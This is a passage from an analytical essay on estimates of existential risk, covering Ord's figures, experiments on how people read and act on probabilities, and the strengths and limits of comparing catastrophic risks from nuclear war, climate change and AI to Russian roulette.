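| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km across hits every 10 million years or so | Geological record and telescope observations | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they occur, limited on timing and global effects | 1 in 10,000 |
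| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | Less than 1% chance of more than 4 degrees of warming | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong that natural ones will increase, little on accidents or engineered pathogens | 1 in 30 if engineered, 1 in 10,000 if natural |
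| AI | No figure | Little data and little rigorous modelling | 1 in 10 |

RAND's figures are for the event itself, while Ord's are for the loss of humanity's future. Where both give a frequency for the event, they agree fairly well. RAND's rate of one supereruption every 15,000 years is about 1 in 150 per century, and Ord uses 1 in 200. But RAND gives no probability for the two dangers that Ord ranks highest.

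Willis and colleagues explain that the evidence is too thin, and that they would have low confidence in any probability for the newest risks, even one from structured questioning of experts. They also object to the comparison itself, because the six dangers arise from very different processes and they thought a focus on probabilities would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they describe for each danger how a catastrophe could unfold, how well researchers understand each step, and where people could intervene.

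They then sort the dangers by how far the consequences would spread and how good the evidence is. They rate their confidence as high, medium or low, and warn that low confidence does not mean low probability. For example, they have low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe would turn into the collapse of civilisation.

These ratings help an official decide what kind of work to do. RAND recommends detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and research where better evidence could reduce the uncertainty. The ratings are less useful for dividing a budget. RAND found little evidence on either AI or engineered pathogens, so its ratings of the evidence are no reason to spend more on one than the other. An official who has to choose will need some view, written down or not, of which is more likely or worse.

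Ranges keep some of the information in a single number while showing the uncertainty. Risks can be ranked when their ranges don't overlap. Even with the factor of three in Ord's caption, the lowest value for AI is about ten times the highest for nuclear war, so AI ranks higher. The range for engineered pandemics overlaps with AI's, so those two are best left unranked.

Direction of change is easier to judge than size. Ord reported directions of change in his 2024 update, and he assessed climate change in steps, starting with how much carbon people will emit and how much warming that will cause. RAND expected the risks from supervolcanoes and asteroids to stay level or fall over the next decade and the others to rise, though it could not say by how much for AI. Readers can use the direction of change to judge whether a danger needs more attention than before, but not to rank dangers. A one-in-a-billion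 risk that doubles is still far smaller than a one-in-ten risk that falls slightly.

Funders can also spread their support across several risks instead of backing only the one with the highest estimate. The commenters under titotal's post disagreed about whether the optimizer's curse is enough to justify this. David T thought it obviously was, because a funder who backs only the top-ranked threat has probably picked the one with the largest error and neglected the greatest danger. The commenter simon replied that the top-ranked option still seems most likely to be the best, but also argued that if a funder is known to back only the highest number, people seeking the money have a reason to supply high numbers. MaxReith argued that spreading the effort does better if returns diminish, so that the thousandth person working on a problem achieves less than the first. Jack_S thought that a large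 and very uncertain risk was a good subject for research, because a better estimate could redirect many other people's efforts.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Whether a policy suits the whole range depends on its cost. Suppose a measure would remove one hundredth of the risk that AI causes human extinction. With eight billion people alive, it would save 8 million lives on average if that risk were 10 percent, about 300,000 at the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent, and 8,000 at 0.01 percent. If the same money could save 5,000 lives elsewhere, the measure is worth taking at all three estimates, so nobody needs to settle which is right. If the money could save a million lives elsewhere, the measure is worth taking only when the risk is above 1.25 percent. That threshold falls between the superforecasters'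 median and the AI experts' 3 percent, so a government would still have to decide whose estimate to believe.

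## Experiments on how people read and use these probabilities

A government that has decided whose estimates to believe could still use them badly. It has to judge how large each chance is and then decide what to spend on several dangers at once. Psychologists have run experiments on both tasks, mostly with members of the public and often with medical risks.

### Dividing a budget among three dangers

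Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. Each participant divided $100 million between reducing the risks of three independent disasters, aiming to maximise the chance that none would happen.

For each disaster, participants learned how likely it was and how far the whole budget would reduce that chance. Half the budget would buy half the reduction. If s is the chance of surviving a danger without new spending, and a is what the full budget would add, then spending a fraction v of the budget gives a survival chance of s + av. Humanity has to survive all three dangers, so the best plan maximises the product:

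(s1 + a1v1) × (s2 + a2v2) × (s3 + a3v3)

Because the chances of surviving each catastrophe multiply, the value of raising one depends on the proportion by which it rises. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4 percent and a 40 percent chance of surviving, which makes the chance of surviving both 1.6 percent. Raising the first chance to 9 percent does more good than raising the second to 80 percent. The first change multiplies the chance of surviving both by 2.25, to 3.6 percent, while the second only doubles it, to 3.2 percent.

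The best allocation depends on s divided by a, which is the share of the budget that it would take to double the chance of surviving that danger. The lower this ratio, the more urgent the danger. Spending on a danger raises its ratio, so the money should go to the danger with the lowest ratio until it draws level with the next lowest, then to both equally, and so on until the budget runs out. Suppose the three dangers look like this:

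| Danger | Chance of surviving it now | Points added by the full budget | Cost of doubling survival | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20 | $50 million | $75 million |
| B | 40% | 40 | $100 million | $25 million |
| C | 60% | 30 | $200 million | Nothing |

The first $50 million goes to A, which brings its ratio up to B's, and the two then share the rest. The chance of surviving all three dangers rises from 2.4 to 7.5 percent. An even split would raise it to 6.2 percent. Spending everything on B, where money buys the most percentage points, would raise it to only 4.8 percent.

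In the first experiment, 783 people passed an attention check, and each worked through six of 120 such tasks. On average they spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when one danger gets all the money and about 1.10 when all three get equal shares. The best plans averaged 0.83 and the participants' plans 1.03. Some of that evenness may come from averaging different people's answers, since three people who each give all the money to a different danger produce a perfectly even average.

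Averaging doesn't explain the participants' other error, which was to take too little account of how likely they already were to survive each danger. They did give more money to dangers where it would achieve more, as they should. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the individual allocations, with one weight for the effect of money and another for the existing chance of survival. The fitted weights were 2.98 and 3.63 for the best plans, and 2.39 and 0.97 for the participants' plans. Participants therefore gave the effect of money about four-fifths of the weight they should have, and the chance of survival only about a quarter.

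Participants' answers also didn't fit the pattern expected if they had misread the goal and maximised the sum of the three survival chances instead of the product. They would then have put all their money on the danger with the largest a.

A second experiment gave new participants the same tasks in two other wordings. The first experiment had described how much the money would lower the chance of each disaster. In the second, one group of 797 read how much it would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance. In the example above, the factor is 3 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C, so participants could rank the dangers correctly by comparing these factors, without further arithmetic.

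Neither wording helped. The allocations correlated strongly with those in the first experiment (0.83 and 0.90), and the fitted weight on survival fell to 0.34 and 0.40. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59 percent of those who saw it failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups. Elga and colleagues also report a test that found no difference between the average allocations under the three wordings, but it could not have found one, because three shares of a budget always average one third. The correlations are better evidence, and a further analysis that allowed for this constraint found no significant difference.

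Elga and colleagues recommend offering decision makers several complete spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of having them compare projects one at a time. Someone choosing between the three plans in the example would see 7.5, 6.2 and 4.8 percent and could pick the highest. The advice is sensible, but the experiments did not test it, and whoever draws up the plans would still need to know how far money can reduce each risk.

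### What the error would cost on Ord's figures

In the paper's sample task, the three disasters have chances of 98, 91 and 57 percent, so the chance of surviving all three is less than one in a thousand. Ord's estimates are far lower. When Elga presented the study on the EA Forum, a commenter named Vasco objected that the effect nearly vanishes if every risk is below about 10 percent. The total gain from reducing several risks is then close to the sum of the separate gains, so a funder can rank projects by how many percentage points of risk each removes per dollar.

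Elga agreed that the effect is modest in such cases and calculated its size. If humanity has a chance s1 of surviving one danger and s2 of surviving another, a small cut in the first risk increases the chance of surviving both by s2/s1 times as much as an equal cut in the second. Cutting the larger risk is therefore worth 10 percent more when the survival chances are 90 and 99 percent, and about 24 percent more when they are 80 and 99 percent.

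By the same formula and Ord's figures, a small cut in AI risk is worth about 7 percent more than an equal cut in pandemic risk and 11 percent more than one in nuclear risk. These differences are trivial compared with a possible threefold error in the estimates, and would matter only to someone who thought AI far more dangerous than Ord does.

Vasco's objection makes the participants' other error, spreading money too evenly, look worse. If the risks are small and every dollar spent on a given danger buys the same reduction, the best plan usually puts the whole budget into the danger that is cheapest to reduce. But in practice returns usually diminish, so an even spread that counted as a mistake in the experiment could be a reasonable way to fund real work. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of constant returns is unrealistic.

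### Paying to remove a bullet

The economist Richard Zeckhauser devised a problem about Russian roulette that tests a similar intuition. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky discussed it in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. Someone has to play, but can first pay to have one bullet removed. Would he pay more to go from four bullets to three, or from one to none?

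Either payment lowers his chance of death by one in six. Most people feel they would pay much more to remove the only bullet, because that makes them safe.

According to the economic argument, a player should pay more to remove a bullet in the four-bullet game than in the one-bullet game. With four bullets, three chambers stay loaded whether or not he pays. If one of them comes up, he dies and has no use for any money he saved. He should therefore consider only the other three chambers, one of which is loaded unless he pays. Among those three, paying removes a one in three chance of death, compared with one in six in the one-bullet game.

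Let u(w) be the value of being alive with wealth w, and let death have a value of zero. The most he should pay to remove the only bullet is the sum x for which u(w − x) = 5/6 × u(w). The most he should pay to go from four bullets to three is the sum y for which 3/6 × u(w − y) = 2/6 × u(w), so u(w − y) = 2/3 × u(w). Two-thirds is less than five-sixths, so y is larger than x.

In another version, the player compares removing one bullet out of four with removing both bullets out of two. Leaving aside the cases where he would die even if he paid, each payment removes a one in three chance of death, so he should pay the same for each. Most people would pay more to remove both bullets, and some specialists in decision theory have admitted that they felt the same at first.

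The forum post *Zeckhauser's roulette* explains that the argument assumes the player has no heirs and his remaining money disappears when he dies. If he values money left to his family as much as money he spends himself, removing each bullet is worth about the same to him. Human extinction fits the no-heirs assumption better than one person's death does, because it leaves nobody to inherit.

One reader of the post defended the usual answer on grounds of regret. In the two-bullet game, he pictured himself as a miser who could have avoided death by paying a little more. In the four-bullet game, he would risk death either way. Someone who dreads that regret may not be misjudging the probabilities.

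If people do value eliminating a danger more than an equal reduction in a danger that remains, they will undervalue much of the work on existential risk. Going from two loaded chambers to one, as Ord expects humanity to do, lowers the risk by as much as going from one to none, but leaves one chamber loaded. The same preference would favour projects that could eliminate a small danger. On Ord's figures, ending all existential risk from nuclear war would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk. Cutting the AI risk from 10 percent to 9 would remove ten times as much, but might feel like a smaller achievement because most of the danger would remain.

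Elga's participants made a related mistake by giving too little weight to improving a low chance of survival. Still, Zeckhauser's problem is a thought experiment about a person's own life, and it is weak evidence about how officials spend public money.

### One in twelve or ten in 120

Ord gives his odds as "1 in X", and that format can affect how large a risk seems. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues gave Italian volunteers short medical or social scenarios and asked how high the probability seemed. Each person saw only one wording. The table shows the average ratings.

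| Scenario | One wording | Equivalent wording | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching malaria in Kenya | 1 in 200: 3.8 | 5 in 1,000: 3.1 | 7 points |
| Catching hepatitis A in Kenya | 1 in 200: 3.9 | 5 in 1,000: 2.9 | 7 points |
| Down syndrome in a pregnancy | 1 in 12: 7.5 | 10 in 120: 6.2 | 11 points |
| Down syndrome in a pregnancy | 3 in 48: 3.9 | 10 in 160: 3.7 | 7 points |
| Domestic violence in Peru | 2 in 5: 5.0 | 40 in 100: 4.9 | 7 points |

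In the first three rows, people judged the same probability to be larger when it was written as "1 in X". In the last two, neither wording began with a one, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the "1 in" form caused the effect, since a general tendency to react to smaller denominators would have shown up in all five rows. People also worried more about the malaria risk when it was written as 1 in 200, though they thought the disease equally severe either way.

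Later researchers confirmed the effect but found it smaller. In *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014) ran five replications, three of which found no statistically significant effect. When they combined these with the original experiments, covering 11 comparisons and 1,131 people, the average difference was 0.42 standard deviations. Participants' skill with numbers did not change the size of the effect.

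The effect can also change what people say they would do. In *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, Sirota and Juanchich tested 1,912 British adults in three experiments. In one, participants imagined that they had booked a trip to Kenya and then learned that the risk of malaria was either 1 in 13 or 10 in 130. More chose to cancel after reading 1 in 13. Across the three experiments, "1 in X" raised the odds of the cautious choice by about a third. The decisions were hypothetical, however, and a 2025 review by Ancker, Benda and colleagues, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found much stronger evidence that number formats change perceptions than that they change health behaviour.

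Earlier research reviewed by Sirota and Juanchich found that "1 in X" also makes a chance seem larger than a percentage does. "One in six" may therefore alarm readers more than "17 percent". This should have little effect on how readers rank the risks in Ord's table, since he gives all the odds in the same form. It is more likely to distort comparisons between sources. Ord's "1 in 10" for AI is much higher than the superforecasters' "0.38 percent", but the difference in format may make the gap seem even larger. Writing the lower figure as "1 in 263" would remove the effect of format.

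These experiments used chances between 1 in 200 and 2 in 5, so they cover Ord's largest risks but not his smallest. The changing denominator may cause more trouble for the small ones. Pighin and colleagues warn that people find it hard to compare odds with different denominators, and Ord's denominators run from 6 to a billion, with larger ones meaning smaller risks. A common denominator would avoid this. Out of a million, Ord's estimates are 100,000 for AI, about 33,000 for engineered pandemics, 1,000 for nuclear war and one for asteroids and comets.

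Format matters even more when people have to produce a number themselves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, asking for odds sharply lowered the estimates. Before giving odds, respondents had seen examples such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, which probably pulled their answers down. The lower estimates don't contradict the 1-in-X effect, which concerns how people react to a number they are given.

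Public estimates can be unstable even when the format stays the same. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 survey of 395 Americans, found a median estimate of 5 percent for human extinction within a century. It also describes two earlier surveys by Spencer Greenberg, each of more than 200 people, that asked the same question about the next 50 years. The median was 1 percent in one and 0.00001 percent in the other, a hundred thousand times lower. Many of the 395 Americans said they were confident in their answers, but 49 volunteered that they rarely or never thought about the subject. People who have given it so little thought may answer "1 percent" just to mean "very unlikely".

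### Words instead of odds

Research on how people interpret words for probability supports Ord's decision to publish numbers. Earlier studies found that people attach very different numbers to labels such as "rare" and "highly likely". *How should risk be communicated to children*, a study of five ways to present probabilities, used such labels but did not match them to numbers, because the researchers thought the differences were too large to do so meaningfully.

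Official definitions can be just as far from ordinary usage. According to *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*, the European Union defines a "common" side effect as one with a 1 to 10 percent chance, "uncommon" as 0.1 to 1 percent and "rare" as 0.01 to 0.1 percent. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2013 international survey on human extinction that labelled a chance of 1 in 100 "No chance, almost no chance" and 2 in 10 "Slight possibility". Ord's 3 percent for engineered pandemics would be "common" on the European scale but close to "almost no chance" on the survey's scale. His total of one in six would be roughly a "slight possibility" on the survey's scale.

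In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, people who read only a verbal description of a risk gave higher and less accurate estimates than people who also saw the number. The gap was widest for the least likely side effects. If the same is true of existential risks, calling an asteroid catastrophe "very unlikely" could lead readers to estimate a chance far above Ord's one in a million. The findings give less reason to expect readers to overestimate the risk from AI, which Ord puts much higher.

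### Comparisons with games of chance

No published experiment seems to have tested whether comparing existential risk to Russian roulette helps people understand the probability or changes what they are willing to do about the risk. A few studies have tested similar comparisons.

Pighin and colleagues tested a neutral gambling comparison by telling patients in an Italian maternity ward to imagine drawing a ball from a jar of white balls and one or more red ones, where a red ball meant catching malaria. The 1-in-X effect persisted, with patients rating the risk at 3.7 when the jar held one red ball in 200 and at 3.1 when it held five in 1,000. An earlier group from the same kind of ward had rated it at 3.8 and 3.1 without the jar, so imagining a draw seems to have changed very little. In another experiment, a picture with an icon for each person removed the effect.

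However, a jar of coloured balls is much less frightening than a gun, and the context of a probability can strongly affect how people interpret it. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) showed this effect in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, where they told participants an imaginary patient's risk of dying after catching the disease. Some participants saw risks that clashed with the patient's description. These participants rated a 0.1 percent risk for an 85-year-old man with two health conditions as higher than a 20 percent risk for a healthy 30-year-old man. Their existing beliefs about who was in danger outweighed a 200-fold difference in the stated probability.

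Comparing a one-in-six risk to Russian roulette might similarly make the danger feel more immediate than "17 percent this century" does, but it might also put readers off. Participants in the same research thought it less helpful to see the absolute chances of other risks they faced, and Freeman and colleagues note that comparisons between very different kinds of risk can seem manipulative. These findings don't show how people react to Ord's comparison, because the researchers studied a disease that threatened individuals during a pandemic.

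*The Roulette Wheel*, a medical article, discusses which game of chance doctors should use to explain the odds of a treatment. It warns against a dartboard because patients may believe that good aim can improve their result. A casino wheel makes it clear that the outcome depends on luck. The same reasoning suggests that a spun revolver conveys chance well, but this is an argument about metaphors, and the article is about individual patients.

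The Extinction Gambling Task is the experiment most like playing Russian roulette repeatedly. In *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024) had 157 people choose 100 times between a safe lottery and a risky one. The safe lottery gave an even chance of winning one penny. The risky one gave a 47.5 percent chance of winning ten pence and a 5 percent chance of "extinction", after which the player could earn nothing more. Players who went extinct kept their earlier winnings in one version of the task and lost them in the other.

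The best strategy for players who could keep their winnings was to choose the safe lottery for the first 56 rounds, while there was still a lot to lose, and the risky one after that. Real players took more risks towards the end, but they were already choosing the risky lottery about 47 percent of the time halfway through. When extinction wiped out everything, that figure was only 10 percent, and their choices over the whole game were close to the best strategy. People can evidently adjust to how much they would lose from extinction when the rules are clear and the stakes are a few pounds. The experiment provides little evidence on roulette as a way of explaining risk, since players knew the exact odds and didn't have to interpret a metaphor.

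Researchers could easily test the effect of wording directly by giving separate groups the same estimate as "17 percent", "one in six", the chance of rolling a six with a die, or the chance of losing at Russian roulette. They could then ask each group to restate the probability, say how worried they were, and divide a real donation between preventing existential risks and another cause. Comparing the die and roulette groups would show how much the image of a gun changes people's responses, since the odds are identical.

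## Where the Russian roulette analogy fits and where it misleads

Whether the comparison with Russian roulette is accurate depends on what the speaker is claiming. Some speakers mean that a risk is large, some that people keep running the same risk, and some that a few people are imposing it on everyone else. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

### Rees, Guterres and Russell

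Martin Rees applied the comparison to the Cold War. In his 2003 book, in a passage that Lofthouse quotes, he called the gamble "blazingly foolish" for anyone who doesn't place very little value on life. In a 2012 letter to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, fifty years after the Cuban missile crisis, he agreed that nuclear deterrence worked in a sense, as people often say. But he argued that this didn't make the gamble wise, because someone who plays Russian roulette with one or two bullets will probably survive too.

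The former trader Nassim Taleb made a similar argument in *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), in a passage that appears in Farnam Street's *Nassim Taleb on the Notion of Alternative Histories*. He imagines a bored tycoon who offers someone $10 million to play one round. In five of the six possible histories the player ends up rich, and his family and neighbours may treat him as a role model because they never see the history in which he dies.

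The roulette analogy is a good reply to anyone who defends a policy only by pointing out that it ended well. A defender of deterrence can still argue that disarming would have been more dangerous, and the analogy misleads here because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe. Rees answered part of that argument when he wrote that he would not have accepted a one in six chance of a war that killed hundreds of millions, even if the alternative had been a certain Soviet invasion of Western Europe. That leaves open the possibility that disarming would have made nuclear war itself more likely.

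Rees also complained that people had been "dragooned" into the gamble. He wondered what odds most European citizens would have accepted if anyone had asked for their informed consent.

In *Secretary-General's special address on climate action "A Moment of Truth"*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2024) used the same image without giving a probability of catastrophe: "We are playing Russian roulette with our planet." Just before that, he had cited two forecasts: an 80 percent chance that at least one of the next five years would be more than 1.5 degrees warmer than pre-industrial times, and an even chance that the five-year average would be.

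Those figures are the odds of crossing a temperature line for a few years, though a listener could easily take them for the odds that the gun goes off. Guterres went on to explain that a short time above the line would not mean missing the long-term goal. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at one in a thousand. This doesn't contradict Guterres, who was talking about a much wider range of harm, including the loss of coral reefs that support 300 million people and the disappearance of some small island states. But he never specified which of these harms the bullet stood for.

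Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, applies the analogy to AI companies. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he accused governments of letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. On the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he said that even by the developers' own account, the chance of extinction was "worse than playing Russian roulette", and that they were proceeding "without our permission".

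In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell lists the developers' figures as 10, 20, 25 or even 50 percent. The lowest is a smaller risk than Russian roulette with one bullet, and the highest is equivalent to playing with three. All of them assume that the companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence, so the closest match in Ord's work is his estimate of a 20 percent chance that humanity loses control if AI surpasses it, not the 10 percent in his table. Like Ord's estimates, the developers' figures are based on judgment and have the same weaknesses.

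Russell aimed his criticism at governments because he believes the head of each leading company would like to "disarm" but can't do so alone, since investors would replace anyone who tried. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, compares this competition to the Cold War. A lone roulette player can end the danger by putting the gun down, but if Russell is right, a company that stops can't end it because its rivals would continue.

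### One bullet, six chambers

Russian roulette is a fair comparison for the size of a risk when the speaker estimates that risk at about one in six and explains what the bullet stands for, as Ord did. His readers can tell that he thinks humanity will probably survive the century but considers the risk far too high.

The analogy's main weakness is that it suggests the odds are known, as they are in the game, where anybody can work them out by counting chambers. Taleb made this point too, in a passage reproduced on the investment blog Safal Niveshak. He wrote that the risks in roulette are visible to anyone who can multiply and divide by six, but "one does not observe the barrel of reality". Ord's own margin of error would allow anything from one bullet in sixteen chambers to nearly three in six.

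A single trigger also hides where the danger comes from. To represent Ord's table, the gun would need a cylinder with 10,000 chambers and about 1,900 bullets, ignoring any overlap between the dangers:

| Danger | Bullets in 10,000 chambers |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 333 |
| Unforeseen human-caused dangers | 333 |
| Other human-caused dangers | 200 |
| Nuclear war | 10 |
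| Climate change | 10 |
| Other environmental damage | 10 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 |

The cylinder would have to be a hundred times larger to include even one bullet for asteroids and comets. Anyone who wants to reduce the total risk needs to know which risk each bullet represents, because the ways to reduce them have little in common. Even the larger cylinder would have no bullet for war between great powers, which in Ord's account does most of its damage by increasing other risks.

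The outcome is also clearer in the game, because everyone in the room knows whether the gun fired. People might live through an existential catastrophe, in Ord's sense, without noticing it.

A plainer statement can include most of what the Russian roulette analogy leaves out: Ord judges that humanity has about a 17 percent chance of going extinct or permanently losing its prospects in the next hundred years, mostly because of AI and engineered pandemics, and his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. This is less memorable than the analogy, but readers who disagree can see which part to dispute.

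### Pulling the trigger again

Hellman uses roulette mainly to illustrate repetition, describing nuclear deterrence as pulling the trigger every so many years. A risk that looks acceptable once can be almost certain to kill someone who keeps taking it. Taleb imagines a 25-year-old who plays once a year until the age of fifty. The chance of surviving all 25 rounds is about 1 percent. If thousands of people tried it, a handful would survive and be very rich, and the rest would die.

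This calculation assumes that the player spins the cylinder before every pull. Without a new spin, the risk rises from one in six to one in five, then one in four, and a sixth pull would be certain to fire. Writers who compare a repeated danger to roulette nearly always mean the first version, in which every pull carries the same risk regardless of earlier pulls.

Taleb thought real dangers were harder to notice than the bullet in a six-shooter, because reality is like a revolver with hundreds or thousands of chambers. After a few dozen pulls, the player forgets about the bullet and falls into a "numbing false sense of security".

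The player is wrong to relax because, when the cylinder has many chambers, a short run of safe pulls is weak evidence that the revolver is empty. Suppose a revolver is equally likely to be empty or to hold one bullet, and the player spins the cylinder before every pull. The table shows the chance that the revolver is loaded, given that every pull so far has been safe.

| Chambers | After 1 click | After 10 clicks | After 70 clicks |
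|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45% | 14% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 50% | 47% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 48% |

The Russian roulette analogy works best against people who take survival so far as proof of safety. Ten clicks are good evidence that a six-shooter is empty, but after seventy clicks from a gun with a thousand chambers, the player is almost as uncertain as before. The superpowers have faced each other with large nuclear arsenals for about seventy years, so if the danger is one in a thousand each year, we could hardly detect it from their record so far. Ord measures risk per century, and on that scale humanity has not yet completed its first trigger pull with nuclear weapons.

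In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman used Russian roulette to warn against treating past survival as evidence of safety. He was investigating the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but NASA officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the next would be safe. Feynman wrote that someone who survives one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette can take "little comfort" from it before the second.

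Feynman's report also shows where the comparison fails. A player who hears a click learns nothing about how close the bullet was, but shuttles that landed safely came back with damaged seals. On one flight the erosion had gone a third of the way to the depth at which a seal failed in tests, and officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. He added that if the chance of losing a shuttle was not extremely small, a reasonable number of flights should produce troubles and near failures. NASA's managers put that chance at about 1 in 100,000, or one expected loss in 300 years of daily launches, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

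The Strategist's *On the eve of destruction? (Part 2)* uses Russian roulette to argue that surviving two trigger pulls should not make anyone more confident. It also treats nuclear near misses as evidence of a substantial risk, but that point doesn't come from the game, which has no near misses that a player could observe. The article supposes that leaders have a 10 percent chance of mishandling each crisis, and concludes that the world would get through an average of just six before disaster. The average is actually nine, although the cumulative chance of disaster passes one half at the seventh crisis.

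People can also change a real risk between one pull and the next. Feynman counted 16 serious failures of the shuttle's main engines in about 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and three in the second, after engineers had found and fixed many of the faults. But safe flights could also increase the danger, because officials accepted a risk more readily once a shuttle had flown with it. Feynman found that the standards for approving a launch had gradually loosened as a result.

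For this reason, speakers who want people to act usually have to alter the game. Ord lets humanity remove bullets before the trigger is pulled. Guterres called for an exit ramp off the "highway to climate hell" immediately after the line about roulette, and then said "we have control of the wheel". A driver can still steer away from danger, which a roulette player cannot do after pulling the trigger.

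The comparison therefore supports the claim that repeated risks accumulate, but not the claim that the risk stays the same. The difference is easier to see in Hellman's plainer version, a 1 in 500 chance of world war every year. If that rate holds for 80 years, the total risk is about 15 percent. A listener can question whether the rate will hold, which is harder to do with the revolver because the rules of the game keep the risk constant.

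### What the player stands to gain

A Russian roulette player usually gains nothing that would justify the risk, but supporters of a dangerous technology usually think it has large benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison for this reason and names Russell as one of the people who have made it. He thinks developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is more like risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that he expects superintelligence to cure.

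He starts with a simple calculation. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about another 1,400 years. Suppose superintelligence would either kill everyone at once, with probability x, or make that medicine possible. Launching it then raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33 percent, which is still the risk of Russian roulette with two bullets in a six-shooter.

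Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the finished system. The model probably exaggerates how many people would die during a short pause. It assumes that everybody has the same constant risk of death and an average of 40 years to live, so 2.5 percent of people die each year. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, less than a third of the model's rate.

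Bostrom's largest assumption is that only the survival of people already alive counts in this analysis. He leaves future generations for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. The patient in his surgery comparison has a fatal condition because every living person will eventually die. Humanity can continue because new people are born, and on Ord's figures it will probably survive the century. The comparison therefore misleads someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, because it treats humanity as terminally ill.

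The expected benefit also has to be worth the gamble to the people who face it. Bostrom concedes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he allows for this caution, the best waiting times in his model become longer.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for advanced AI, and puts his own at 2 percent. He argues that AI might save humanity from other dangers. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) warns against applying such a limit to each new AI model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. The risk would accumulate more slowly if the releases shared the same uncertainty, such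 as whether systems of a given type are dangerous at all. Still, limiting the risk of each release, like limiting the risk of each pull of the trigger, does not guarantee the same limit for the whole project.

The roulette analogy leaves out benefits, which matters more for some dangers than for others. Fossil fuels have supplied cheap energy, and supporters of nuclear deterrence credit it with preventing invasions. Asteroids bring no benefits, but people don't choose to face them as a roulette player chooses to play. A fair statement of the risk from AI has to mention the diseases it might cure as well as the deaths it might cause.

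### A gun pointed at someone else

In ordinary Russian roulette, the player aims at his own head, but Rees and Russell are complaining about people who aim at others. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* describes a standard philosophical case of this, in which A plays Russian roulette on B. Suppose B is asleep, the gun does not fire, and B never finds out. B has suffered no injury or fear, yet most people think A has done something wrong.

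Philosophers disagree about how to explain this. Some, including Claire Finkelstein and John Oberdiek, hold that exposing someone to a risk can itself harm them. Thomas Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, distinguishes being harmed from being wronged. His example is a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian who never notices her. On many accounts she wrongs him, whether or not the risk is also a harm. The law journal Jotwell's review of Oberdiek's work adds that if risking is wrong in itself, it should not matter that the injury never happened. The victim's later distress can't explain the wrong either.

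For Rees's argument, it is enough that B was wronged. If A cannot excuse himself by pointing out that the gun didn't fire, Cold War leaders need some justification for the risk they imposed beyond the fact that no nuclear war took place.

An absolute right against such risks, however, would forbid almost everything. Smith observes that when A makes toast, there is a chance on the order of one in billions that it starts a fire that kills B. Limiting the right to high risks, such as those of roulette, requires a threshold, and *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that without an adequate account of that threshold, the objection seems fatal to the right. The paper also considers allowing risks in exchange for a duty to compensate people, but finds practical problems with this too. Compensation would be impossible after extinction, since nobody would be left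 to pay or receive it.

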